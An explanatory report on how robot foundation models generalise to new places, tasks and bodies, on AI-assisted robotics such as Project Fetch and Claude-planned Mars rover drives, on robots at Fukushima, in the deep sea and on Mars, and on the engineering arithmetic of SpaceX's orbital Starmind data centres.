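A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on data from many robots and tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from web pictures and text to recognise objects and answer questions about them. They then train it on demonstrations, mostly recorded by people steering robots by remote control. For each moment of a demonstration, the network receives the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink", and predicts the movements that followed. Training adjusts the network until its predictions come close to what the robot did.

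This procedure does not specify which parts of an image matter. If every demonstration comes from one kitchen, a network that reaches towards the window may fit the data as well as one that reaches towards the sink, but only the second works in the next kitchen. Evening light also changes the colours in the image, and a mug with an unusual handle may need a different grip.

The robot also needs some common sense. It has to know to pick up a plate by the edge and to put dirty clothes in the laundry basket rather than on the bed. Physical Intelligence's online post *π0.5* (2025) gives this difficulty as the reason most commercial robots still work in factories and warehouses.

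### Three unfamiliar homes

In the research paper *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a foundation model of the same name, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, in three real homes that were absent from its training data. Wheeled robots with two arms had to put dishes in the sink, an object in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The model had been trained on all three tasks elsewhere, so the experiment tested familiar skills in new rooms with new objects.

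The team ran ten trials of each task and scored them by the share of steps completed. With four dishes, for example, the robot earned one point for picking up each dish and another for placing it in the sink. A robot that picked up all four but got only two into the sink would score 75% without finishing the job. The robots succeeded consistently in all three homes, and their scores were similar to those in the mock rooms where the company made most of its measurements.

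Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They gave every version the same number of different examples, so any improvement had to come from the variety of places. Average scores in unfamiliar mock rooms generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one also trained in the test rooms. Both still made mistakes, but unfamiliar surroundings were no longer the main cause.

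The model needed more than the data from the 104 locations. The roughly 400 hours of household data from wheeled robots made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, the web and written descriptions of each step. Physical Intelligence also tested the model on kinds of object it had never handled, including a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. The full model put 94% of them in the right place, compared with 74% when it was trained without the web data and 31% without data from fixed robot arms in other homes. Fixed arms are lighter and easier to carry from house to house than wheeled robots, so collecting data with them is a fairly cheap way to add variety.

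Some of the remaining failures came from poor judgement, as when a robot kept opening and closing the same drawer. In others, the robot's arm blocked its view of the spill it was meant to wipe, or a cabinet was hard for it to open. Better software might let the robot view the spill from another angle, but opening a cabinet door that is too stiff requires a stronger arm.

### How success grows with variety

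A university study, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), fitted a formula to this relationship. The team trained a separate model for each task, including pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. People recorded the demonstrations with hand-held grippers, so the team did not have to take a robot to every location.

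Lin and colleagues trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 environments, each with a different object, and tested them in eight new environments with new objects. A perfect performance scored 1. If X is the number of training environments and Y is the shortfall from a perfect score, then

Y = β × X^α

where β and α are constants fitted to the results, and α is negative because the shortfall shrinks as X grows.

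After training in 32 environments, the robot scored 0.933 on the mouse task, 0.067 short of a perfect score. Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 environments. These figures imply that the exponent α is about −0.53, so this shortfall roughly halves each time the number of environments quadruples.

Reaching 0.99 looks practical, since the 1,191 environments it requires would take about 19 afternoons. This estimate assumes the pace of four people who needed one afternoon to collect data for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in 32 environments each. But the same curve gives about 95,000 environments for a score of 0.999, which would take the four people every afternoon for four years, for a single task. Even this may be optimistic, because the curve is based on six points, none beyond 32 environments, and assumes that enough variety could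 eventually remove every error.

More demonstrations in the same places helped much less. With 32 environments, scores stopped improving after about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 in each. Without prior training on web images, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

In the final tests, the robots succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials, depending on the task, with 40 trials per task. This is good evidence that a robot can learn one simple skill well enough to use it in most ordinary rooms. Lin and colleagues did not test whether a robot could learn a new task by combining old skills.

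### New tasks and new bodies in 2026

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a later Physical Intelligence model on such combinations. Google DeepMind has concentrated on moving skills between robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes models that can control a humanoid from its feet to its fingers and adapt to other robots. The table shows what was new in each test.

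| Test | What was new | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, household instructions | Four kitchens, two bedrooms and the wording of requests | 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions | Clearly better than π0.5 and π0.6 |
| π0.7, folding a shirt | The combination of task and robot body | 30 by human operators, no count given for the robot | 80% success, against 80.6% for the operators |
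| π0.7, loading an air fryer | The task | No count given | Unfinished when given only the goal, much better with coaching |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Two-armed robot bodies | No count given | Adapted in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples |

The shirt test used a pair of heavy industrial arms. The training data included other tasks on these arms, but all the laundry-folding data came from a smaller, lighter robot. People steering the smaller robot usually tilted its gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the larger arms, the model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited their shape better, so it did more than replay the recorded movements.

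The ten human operators averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots, but they had never folded a shirt with these arms and had no time to practise. Matching them is impressive, though it is a much lower standard than matching people who fold shirts by hand. The number of attempts is also small. If the robot also made 30 attempts, an 80% success rate would be compatible with a true rate between about 61% and 92%.

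Physical Intelligence's online post *π0.7* (2026) describes the air fryer test in more detail. Told only to load a sweet potato, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used the spoken instructions from several such sessions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, after which the robot could load the air fryer without a coach. Nobody had to steer its arms at any point. This method could make it much cheaper to teach robots new jobs, as long as the jobs consist of movements the robot can already make.

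It is unclear how new the task was. After a long search, the company found two recordings of its own robots closing an air fryer, and some related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much training data they cannot be certain which tasks are unseen. They found that the variety of tasks in the training data matters, as well as the variety of places. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth.

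Reported success rates are often above 90% for familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The difference grows when a job has many steps. If the robot cannot retry, it will complete a five-step job 33% of the time when each step succeeds 80% of the time, and 77% of the time when each step succeeds 95% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again will do better, so recovering from errors may matter as much as avoiding them.

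Adapting to a new body from fewer than 200 examples would help an industry that kept redesigning its robots, because each new design would need only a few hours of demonstrations. But Parada gives no success rates for the adapted robots. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that, by DeepMind's own figures, robots are still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

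π0.7 runs on one H100, a powerful data-centre chip, and uses four more when it generates pictures of what each step should achieve. A robot in a home can reach these chips over the internet. Where the connection is slow or unreliable, the model would have to run on the robot itself, as Google's On-Device model does.

Both companies tested their own models and chose the tasks. Independent tests should become easier now that Physical Intelligence lets some outside developers run its latest models on their own robots, as it has since October 2026.

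### Claude and the robot dog

Working in a new environment also takes engineering, both to get unfamiliar equipment running and to design new equipment where nothing suitable exists. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested how much its model Claude could help with the first task (*Project Fetch*, 2025). Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Each team had a day to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude.

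The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot and reading the robot's sensors. The team without Claude believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest way to connect, and made progress only after the organisers gave it a hint. But that team was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at working out how to track the robot's position.

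The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab it. The software the team trained to look for a green ball worked until someone put the ball on green artificial grass. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it cannot give a reliable estimate of how much time Claude saves. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, most of the same programming tasks with almost no human help. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Over three trials, Claude took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds for the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had needed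 181 minutes and the other team 361. Before the 2025 experiment, the best Claude model at the time had failed to connect to the robot when working alone.

Most of that gain came from reading documentation, choosing a method and writing code. Claude still could not get the ball back. It could move the robot behind the ball and line up a push, but it controlled the push poorly. With some practice, people steering by hand learned to watch the ball drift and correct for it. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software.

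The comparison would have been closer with experts in the human teams. The tasks also left out harder parts of robotics, such as controlling the motors in each leg of a robot to make it walk. Anthropic had tested Claude on a task of that kind in simulation, and reported in 2025 that Claude could not yet train a controller for a four-legged robot without human help. Claude did not have to design or build hardware in either phase. It helped Binder design a solar power system, but the system has not been built, so it does not test this ability either.

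Project Fetch is therefore direct evidence that AI can quickly get an existing machine running. It only indirectly supports the claim that AI could design bodies for new environments, because new hardware also needs physical trials, and a twentyfold speedup in the code does not speed up those trials by the same factor.

### Rare failures, long runs and repair

A few dozen trials can show that a robot usually succeeds, but they reveal little about failures that happen once in thousands of attempts. If a robot fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Thirty trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, twice as many as Lin and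 colleagues ran in their study.

Failure rates matter for machines that work all day. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a warehouse robot using Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model packed 165 items an hour. If it worked without a break and one item in 10,000 jammed it, it would stop about once every two and a half days. A warehouse worker could clear the jam in a minute, but on the Moon it could end the robot's work unless another robot could reach it.

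RoboHorizon also reports that a laundry robot using π0.6 worked by itself 92% of the time. If the robot needed a person's help for the other 8%, one person could look after at most 12 such robots, and fewer if two needed help at once. If the robots worked by themselves 99% of the time, one person could look after up to 100.

Most of these tests are also short. The household tasks in the π0.5 trials took two to five minutes, and Google's longer sequences last several minutes. Physical Intelligence announced a memory system in March 2026 that lets its models carry out tasks lasting more than ten minutes, but a mine or a power station runs for years. Over that time, joints loosen, cameras get dirty and cables fray. Black and colleagues removed some trials from their results because a robot had broken down or time had run out. That is reasonable for comparing control software, but their scores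 therefore leave out part of what would stop a robot in practice. None of these experiments tested whether a robot could diagnose and replace its own worn parts.

The gains from varied training data may not extend to places very different from those in the data. Lin and colleagues' formula predicts how well a robot will do in another ordinary room, not in a flooded tunnel or a crater. Every demonstration took place in breathable air and normal gravity. On the Moon, where things weigh a sixth as much, a dropped tool falls more slowly and a wheeled robot has less grip. Developers could vary gravity and lighting in a simulator, but the first robots at a new lunar site would still have to collect much of their own training data while working.

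## Robots in reactors, in the deep sea and on Mars

Some robots have worked for years in places where nobody can reach them to clear a jam or change a part. Their records show how hardware fails, which a five-minute trial in a kitchen cannot. The main physical difficulties are radiation at Fukushima, pressure and the loss of radio contact in the deep sea, and distance on Mars.

### What radiation does to a robot

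The tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the fuel in three reactors melted. It later solidified with the surrounding metal into about 880 tonnes of debris. The debris gives off gamma rays, which harm electronics as well as people.

Gamma rays knock electrons loose in the thin insulating layer inside each transistor in a chip. Most of the electrons escape, but many of the positive charges they leave behind stay trapped. The trapped charge acts like an extra voltage, so the transistor begins to leak current when it should be off and may eventually stop switching. In a camera, leaking current appears as bright specks in the picture. Gamma rays also slowly turn ordinary lens glass brown.

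Because the damage accumulates, engineers judge a component's health mainly by its total dose, as *Real-Time Avoidance of Ionising Radiation Using Layered Costmaps for Mobile Robots* explains. If a part can tolerate a total dose D, and its surroundings deliver radiation at a rate R, it lasts for a time

t = D / R

The plant's operator, TEPCO, reports radiation doses in sieverts, a unit based on harm to the human body. About five sieverts in a short time can kill a person. A camera that tolerates 1,000 sieverts would last ten hours at 100 sieverts an hour and two hours at 500.

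Radiation makes different sensors fail in different ways. *After Fukushima, Vanderbilt researchers study radiation's effects on robots* (Vanderbilt School of Engineering, 2014) describes gamma-ray tests on three kinds of range finder. The infrared one became unreliable, so a robot relying on it might steer by false distances. The sonar one drifted before it failed. The laser one gave steady readings until it suddenly failed at a low dose, so a robot relying on it would get no warning.

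### The robots lost at Fukushima

At Fukushima, remotely operated machines worked well outdoors. Asama (2021), in *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima*, reports that unmanned excavators and dump trucks cleared about 20,000 cubic metres of rubble in seven months. Inside the buildings, small tracked robots began measuring radiation in April 2011. That October, a robot called Quince surveyed the fifth floor of the Unit 2 reactor building, but communication problems disabled it on the way back down.

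In *Nuclearized Robotics*, Kawatsuma counts more than 20 robots used in the emergency response. Two never returned, but radiation effects caused no accidents. The robots that came back were contaminated and exposed their operators to radiation.

Getting inside a containment vessel, the thick shell around a reactor, was harder. The way into Unit 1 was a pipe 10 centimetres wide. TEPCO's *Shape-Shifting Robots Obtain Crucial Intelligence on Conditions Inside Fukushima Reactor* (2015) describes two robots that crawled through it in a straight line, then bent into a C shape to cross the metal grating beyond. Radiation was less than a tenth of the expected level, but the first robot got stuck after measuring 14 of its 18 points. TEPCO cut its cable so it wouldn't tangle the second robot, which measured all 11 of its points.

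Unit 2 was more radioactive. In February 2017 TEPCO sent in a robot to clear a path, expecting it to work for ten hours at 100 sieverts an hour. *Robot probes show Japan reactor cleanup worse than expected* (Yamaguchi, 2017) reports that two of its cameras failed after two hours, which suggests a dose rate of about 500 sieverts an hour. The robot made it back, but it had cleared only part of the path.

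TEPCO then sent a scorpion-shaped robot along the same route. World Nuclear News' *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel* reports that the robot stopped about three metres short of the area beneath the reactor when one of its tracks jammed. TEPCO blamed debris in the drive system, according to *Robot stuck in Fukushima No. 2 reactor on 1st try, abandoned*, and left the robot there.

Radiation, the hazard designers had worried about most, did not directly stop Quince or the scorpion or the first Unit 1 robot, though it may have contributed to the scorpion's loss by cutting the cleaning short. The larger problem was that nobody knew exactly what lay in the way. *From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* describes this as arguably the biggest difficulty at nuclear sites generally, because old drawings and records are often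 incomplete or out of date.

Engineers can remove some of the parts that are vulnerable to radiation. In *Development and Application of Robotics for Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi*, Okada, Hirano and colleagues describe a Hitachi arm that moves by water pressure and springs instead of electric motors. It has no radiation-sensitive sensors, and its flexible structure can survive collisions. Nearby cameras can track a robot like this and show the operator its position. The cameras still need protection, but they can be placed farther from the fuel.

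### Nine-tenths of a gram

TEPCO first tried to collect melted fuel at Fukushima with a long telescopic device. In September 2024, before the device had reached any debris, the cameras at its tip stopped sending pictures. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Radiation resistance* attributes the failure to electric charge that radiation had built up on the camera's circuit board. In later tests, some equipment tolerated less radiation than its manufacturer had specified. TEPCO replaced the cameras and restarted the work on 28 October, about six weeks after the failure, according to ANS's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris*.

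The device retrieved a sample in November 2024 and another in April 2025. Together they weighed about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of the 880 tonnes. Jiji Press' *15 Years On* (2026) reports that the debris was mostly uranium and soft enough to crush, which should help engineers choose tools for removing it.

A much larger robot arm is now inside Unit 2. IRID, a Japanese institute for nuclear decommissioning research, had been working on the project since 2017 and delivered the arm to the plant in April 2026 (IRID, 2026). The arm is 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes and has to pass through an opening with 10 to 20 millimetres to spare.

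During final checks, the brake on one joint of the robot arm would not release. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation* (2026) notes that engineers had recently replaced the joint's drive and tested it before and after assembly. They concluded that the motor had to be replaced. Operators put the arm into the reactor on 2 October, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). The work, which includes cutting away obstructions and mapping the interior, should take about six months. TEPCO expects to collect several more grams of fuel debris in 2027.

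The arm's designers planned for repairs by another machine. A remotely controlled two-armed manipulator in a sealed box outside the reactor can change the arm's tools and cameras. It will need to replace cameras because the ones TEPCO chose can't tolerate all the radiation the job will expose them to. If every camera fails, operators can still withdraw the arm using its control program and a virtual model of the reactor. But if the motor at the arm's tip fails, TEPCO plans to cut off the tip and end the investigation.

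Small, cheap machines have also helped. In March 2026 TEPCO flew drones weighing 95 grams inside Unit 3. Nuclear Engineering International reports that radiation and small batteries limited each flight to between five and ten minutes, but 21 flights in two weeks produced enough video for a 3D map. Коммерсантъ's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026) reports that the footage showed a hole up to three metres wide in the bottom of the steel reactor vessel. TEPCO plans to remove debris through it.

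In 2017 TEPCO expected to start removing the fuel in 2021. It later planned to begin full-scale removal in the early 2030s, and now expects to begin in fiscal 2037 at the earliest, because preparations at Unit 3 will take 12 to 15 years. It has kept its target of finishing the whole clean-up by 2051. Removing 880 tonnes in the 14 years between those dates would mean averaging about 170 kilograms a day. TEPCO has only just begun serious planning for the other two reactors, so the target looks unrealistic.

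### The deep sea

In the sea, pressure rises by about one atmosphere for every ten metres of depth. At 4,500 metres, the water pushes on a camera window ten centimetres across with a force equal to the weight of about 36 tonnes. Engineers protect electronics inside thick shells of titanium, glass or ceramic. They often fill motors with oil at the same pressure as the water outside, so that the casing does not have to withstand a pressure difference.

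Engineers can reproduce deep-sea pressure in a chamber on land before a vehicle dives, which makes pressure a fairly manageable hazard, though shells can still fail. The American research vehicle Nereus reached the deepest part of the ocean in 2009 but probably imploded five years later, at a depth of about 9,900 metres.

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A one-megahertz signal loses nearly nine-tenths of its power every 25 centimetres. Sound travels much farther but carries too little data for good live video, and a reply from a vehicle 4,500 metres down takes about six seconds. A cable can carry both data and power, but the work then depends on it. Patania II, a 25-tonne prototype for collecting metal-rich lumps from the Pacific seabed, missed its planned deep-sea trial in 2019 because of a damaged cable. It reached about 4,500 metres in 2021, but came loose from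 its cable and sat on the bottom for several days until the crew recovered it.

A vehicle without a cable has to carry all its energy. The power needed to push it through water rises with the cube of its speed, v, while its sonar and computers use roughly constant power, P. With a battery that stores energy E, and a constant k that depends on the vehicle's shape and size, its range is

range = E × v / (P + k × v³)

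An underwater robot's range is greatest when propulsion uses half as much power as everything else. Going faster than this wastes energy on drag, while going slower uses more energy over the same distance because the sonar and computers run for longer. Better software could choose the best speed and a shorter route, but going much farther would take a larger battery or a more efficient vehicle.

The University of Gothenburg's autonomous vehicle Ran could dive to 3,000 metres and travel about 300 kilometres on one charge. In 2022 it covered more than 1,000 kilometres in 27 days of surveys beneath an Antarctic ice shelf, reaching up to 17 kilometres in from the edge. It had to navigate by itself because the ice kept it from surfacing for a satellite fix. When the team returned in January 2024, Ran completed one dive under the ice and then disappeared. The university never found it, so it could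 not find out what had gone wrong or correct the fault in the next vehicle.

### Driving on Mars

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes over 12 minutes to arrive. In December 2025 the distance was about 362 million kilometres and the delay about 20 minutes. A driver on Earth would see a rock 20 minutes late, and the command to stop would take another 20 minutes to reach the rover. On 10 December NASA's Perseverance rover covered 246 metres in two and a half hours. At that pace, it would have travelled about 66 metres in the 40 minutes before the command arrived.

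Stopping often for instructions would be safer but very slow. If the rover had stopped every ten metres on that drive, it would have spent 16 hours waiting for signals. Human planners instead send it waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Perseverance finds its own way between them with AutoNav, which builds a height map from camera images, compares possible paths and steers around obstacles. But AutoNav can map only the ground visible from the rover, so it cannot plan far ahead.

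For the drives on 8 and 10 December, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Anthropic's model Claude choose the waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving. Claude then used orbital images and terrain data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

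The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made only minor changes. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not received, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow passage, so the engineers split that part of the route into shorter segments. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

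Over two drives, Claude planned 456 metres of safe driving, with people checking the plan and AutoNav helping during the drives. The engineers estimate that using Claude would halve the time they spend planning routes. Two drives are too few to show how often it would make a serious mistake, and one such mistake can end a mission. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into soft sand and never got out. Perseverance has since set the record for the total distance driven on another world, but people planned the routes for most of that distance.

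Martian soil has also made digging difficult. NASA's InSight lander, which reached Mars in 2018, carried a probe meant to hammer itself up to five metres into the ground. Its designers expected loose soil to fall around it and grip it. The soil clumped instead, so the probe bounced in its hole. The team tried for nearly two years to help it dig by using the lander's scoop, but gave up with the probe barely below the surface.

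### How much of the delay AI could remove

In reactors, in the deep sea and on Mars, engineers have usually coped with hazards they could measure and reproduce beforehand. Unexpected rubble or soil has caused many of the worst setbacks, and a small fault can end a mission when nobody can repair the machine. Better AI would help with some of these problems.

On Mars, AI could make much more use of hardware that already works. A rover driving five hours a day at Perseverance's pace on 10 December would cover about 180 kilometres in a year, more than four times the distance Perseverance covered in its first five years. The real gain would be smaller, because Perseverance often stops to study rocks and has little power to spare. But a rover that could safely choose its own route and work schedule would lose much less time waiting for people.

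An AI controlling the scorpion robot might have detected its tracks slipping and backed out sooner. It could also have compared the camera pictures with thousands of simulated rubble piles and perhaps chosen another path. But the robot would still have had the same tracks and faced a passage that nobody had fully cleared. In 2015 the second shape-changing robot succeeded after the first got stuck, so a spare machine can be as valuable as better control.

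Japan plans to use more AI at Fukushima. 김 (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, cites a report in the newspaper Nikkei that the government and TEPCO will set up a consortium of companies and universities by the end of the year. They are considering survey drones, robots that gather data, and arms that cut and remove pipes. The industry ministry plans a related budget of about 400 billion yen.

How much time this saves depends on what the 12 to 15 years of preparation at Unit 3 involve. If half of that time were design, analysis and paperwork, and AI did that half ten times as fast, preparation would still take about seven to eight years. The other half would be physical work, such as installing equipment and possibly demolishing a contaminated building next door (World Nuclear News, *Fuel debris removal from Fukushima reactors delayed*). Enough robots could speed that up too. However, Energy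 Connects' *Japan's Fukushima Clean-Up Offers a Blueprint for Nuclear Recovery* attributes part of the slow progress to extreme caution, which would probably ease only after the robots had built up a good safety record.

Robots cheap enough to lose, like the drones in Unit 3, would also speed up learning. They help less where the only way in is narrow, because a failed robot or its cable can block the next one.

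Better hardware takes longest to reach robots on Mars. The Curiosity rover landed in 2012, and within about a year sharp rocks began tearing holes in its thin aluminium wheels. Engineers changed how they drove it and designed thicker wheels for Perseverance, which landed in 2021. AI might have produced the new design in days, but good opportunities to launch to Mars come only about every 26 months, and the journey takes around seven months. Replacing Curiosity's wheels would also have required a machine on Mars that could fit the new ones.

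## Moving computers into orbit

SpaceX, the American rocket company, plans to run AI in orbit, another place where nobody can fit a new part. Its proposed network, Starmind, would consist of up to a million satellites, each carrying AI chips, solar panels and a radiator. Moving to orbit would avoid some of the limits on Earth. Unlike the lunar factories, the plan already has a licence, a published design and a date for its first test flights.

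### Sunlight without land or a grid

A satellite can stay in sunlight nearly all the time if it follows the line between day and night. Boucher (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, says AI1, the first Starmind model, is intended for this "dawn-dusk" orbit. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) reports that SpaceX expects about 250 watts from each square metre of panel. Binder's solar field at a sunny site on Earth would average about 40, so a panel in orbit would produce roughly six times as much.

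The satellites also need no land or grid connection. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* says connecting a large new data centre to the grid takes five to eight years in the United States or Europe. The satellites send down only data, so their waste heat stays in space.

Not every satellite would get constant sunlight. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing that answers objections to the licence, includes a sample layout of 998,240 satellites. Half of them would follow orbits tilted by about 30 degrees to the equator. These satellites would spend roughly a quarter to a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow, so they would need large batteries or have to stop work while in shadow.

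### The licence and the hardware

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved Starmind on 25 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), SpaceX must have one satellite working by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full number by 2040.

Under SpaceX's licence, four of the six altitude bands still need an approved plan for dealing with debris, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). The FCC accepted the existing plan only below 600 kilometres, according to Canales's *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (2026), and every satellite in SpaceX's sample layout is higher than that. The FCC also required no financial bond and said that judging the project's commercial viability was not its job. The licence therefore gives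 SpaceX permission to try, but does not show whether the satellites will work or be profitable.

SpaceX describes Starmind as a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power, as quoted in the FCC's February notice of the application (FCC, 2026). A million AI1 satellites would use at most 150 gigawatts, and the Sun's total output is about 2.5 million billion times that.

SpaceX's project page, *Starmind*, lists the AI1 satellite's computing power as 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, about as much as one modern rack of AI chips uses on the ground. The satellite would be 70 metres across and 20 metres tall. SpaceX plans to launch two prototypes in early 2027 and begin mass production late that year.

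On 1 December 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a space version of its Vera Rubin computing platform, which it designed with SpaceX (Jewett (2026), *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). The platform, Kyber Galaxy, will go into Starmind satellites and perhaps other companies' spacecraft, according to Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*.

Much smaller computers have already flown. The Next Web reports that the start-up Starcloud launched one of Nvidia's H100 chips in November 2025 and used it the next month to run a language model and do some training. An H100 uses about 0.7 kilowatts, so AI1 would have to power and cool about 170 times as much equipment.

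Google is pursuing the same idea in Project Suncatcher, a partnership with the satellite company Planet Labs. Google's 2025 study for the project describes a cluster of 81 satellites flying within a kilometre of its centre. This spacing would let lasers carry data between the satellites fast enough for their chips to work as one computer. Google planned to test the hardware with two prototypes by early 2027.

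### Cooling in a vacuum

Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away. A data centre on the ground passes its heat to air or water, whereas a satellite can only radiate it as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power P that a surface radiates:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

A is the surface's area, T is its absolute temperature, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^−8 watts per square metre per K⁴. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates heat. It is 1 for a perfect radiator, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

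Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* takes the radiator's area, 110 square metres, from SpaceX's website. If both faces radiate, A is 220 square metres. Nearly all the electricity that the chips use becomes heat, so at peak power the radiator must shed 150,000 watts:

T = [150,000 / (0.9 × 5.67 × 10^−8 × 220)]^(1/4) = 340 K

That is 67°C. SpaceX's design figure of about 1,400 watts per square metre fits this reading, because 110 square metres would then shed 154 kilowatts. To shed that much heat, a single face would have to be far too hot for the chips, so the figure must be per square metre of panel with both faces radiating.

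| Heat to shed | Faces radiating | Radiator temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (average load) | both | 322 K (48°C) |
| 150 kW (peak load) | both | 340 K (67°C) |
| 150 kW, plus 12 kW absorbed from Earth | both | 346 K (73°C) |
| 150 kW | one | 404 K (131°C) |

The third row allows for Earth's infrared glow, which would add about 12 kilowatts even if the radiator stayed edge-on to the planet. If one face turned directly towards the Sun and absorbed a fifth of the sunlight, it would take in another 30 kilowatts. SpaceX plans to avoid this by keeping the radiator edge-on to the Sun.

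The chips have to be hotter than the coolant, and the coolant hotter than the radiator. Data centres on Earth often cool AI chips with water at up to about 45°C. AI1's radiator would be close to that temperature at average load but well above it at peak load, so the chips would have to run hotter or slow down. A hotter radiator can be smaller, because raising its temperature from 340 K to 360 K (67°C to 87°C) increases the heat it radiates per square metre by about a quarter.

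Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* compares AI1 with the International Space Station. The station sheds about 70 kilowatts of heat from 422 square metres of radiator, and AI1 would shed about eight times as much per square metre. Part of the difference is due to temperature. The station's coolant is close to freezing, and a surface that cold radiates less than half as much heat as one at 340 K. The rest would have to come from careful pointing and smaller safety margins.

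Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has answered doubts about cooling by pointing to the company's more than 10,000 Starlink communications satellites. These satellites are good evidence that SpaceX can build radiators, but each handles far less heat than AI1 would. Nothing in the calculation shows the design to be impossible, but nobody has tested whether pumps, seals and a large folding radiator full of liquid can work for years while small pieces of debris hit them. SpaceX plans to include spare pumping loops and shielding.

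### Lifting 100 gigawatts a year

SpaceX aims to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, nearly twice the average of about 55 gigawatts that all the world's data centres used in 2025. Meeting that goal would take about 670,000 AI1 satellites a year at their peak rating, so SpaceX would reach its licensed limit of a million satellites in 18 months.

SpaceX gives AI1 a power of 70 kilowatts per ton. If that means peak power and metric tonnes, each satellite weighs about 2.1 tonnes, and the yearly mass is

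100,000,000 kW / 70 kW per tonne = 1.43 million tonnes

Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX has launched about 7,400 tonnes since 2023, more than four-fifths of everything the world sent to orbit. The goal is to launch more than 190 times as much in a single year.

The plan depends on Starship, a large reusable rocket that should carry about 100 tonnes per launch. At that capacity, the goal would take about 14,300 launches a year, or 39 a day. SpaceX's share prospectus mentions only "thousands of launches per year", and meeting the goal with fewer launches would require a larger rocket or lighter satellites. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared at three sites. Those could lift one gigawatt, or 1% of the goal. By the start of December 2026, Starship had reached orbit twice.

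Even the licence's deadlines would require far more launches than that. The table assumes 100-tonne loads and no replacements for failed satellites.

| Deadline | Satellites in orbit | Launches since the previous row | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 2,100 | 240 (from the end of 2026) |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 8,600 | 2,900 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 10,700 | 5,400 |

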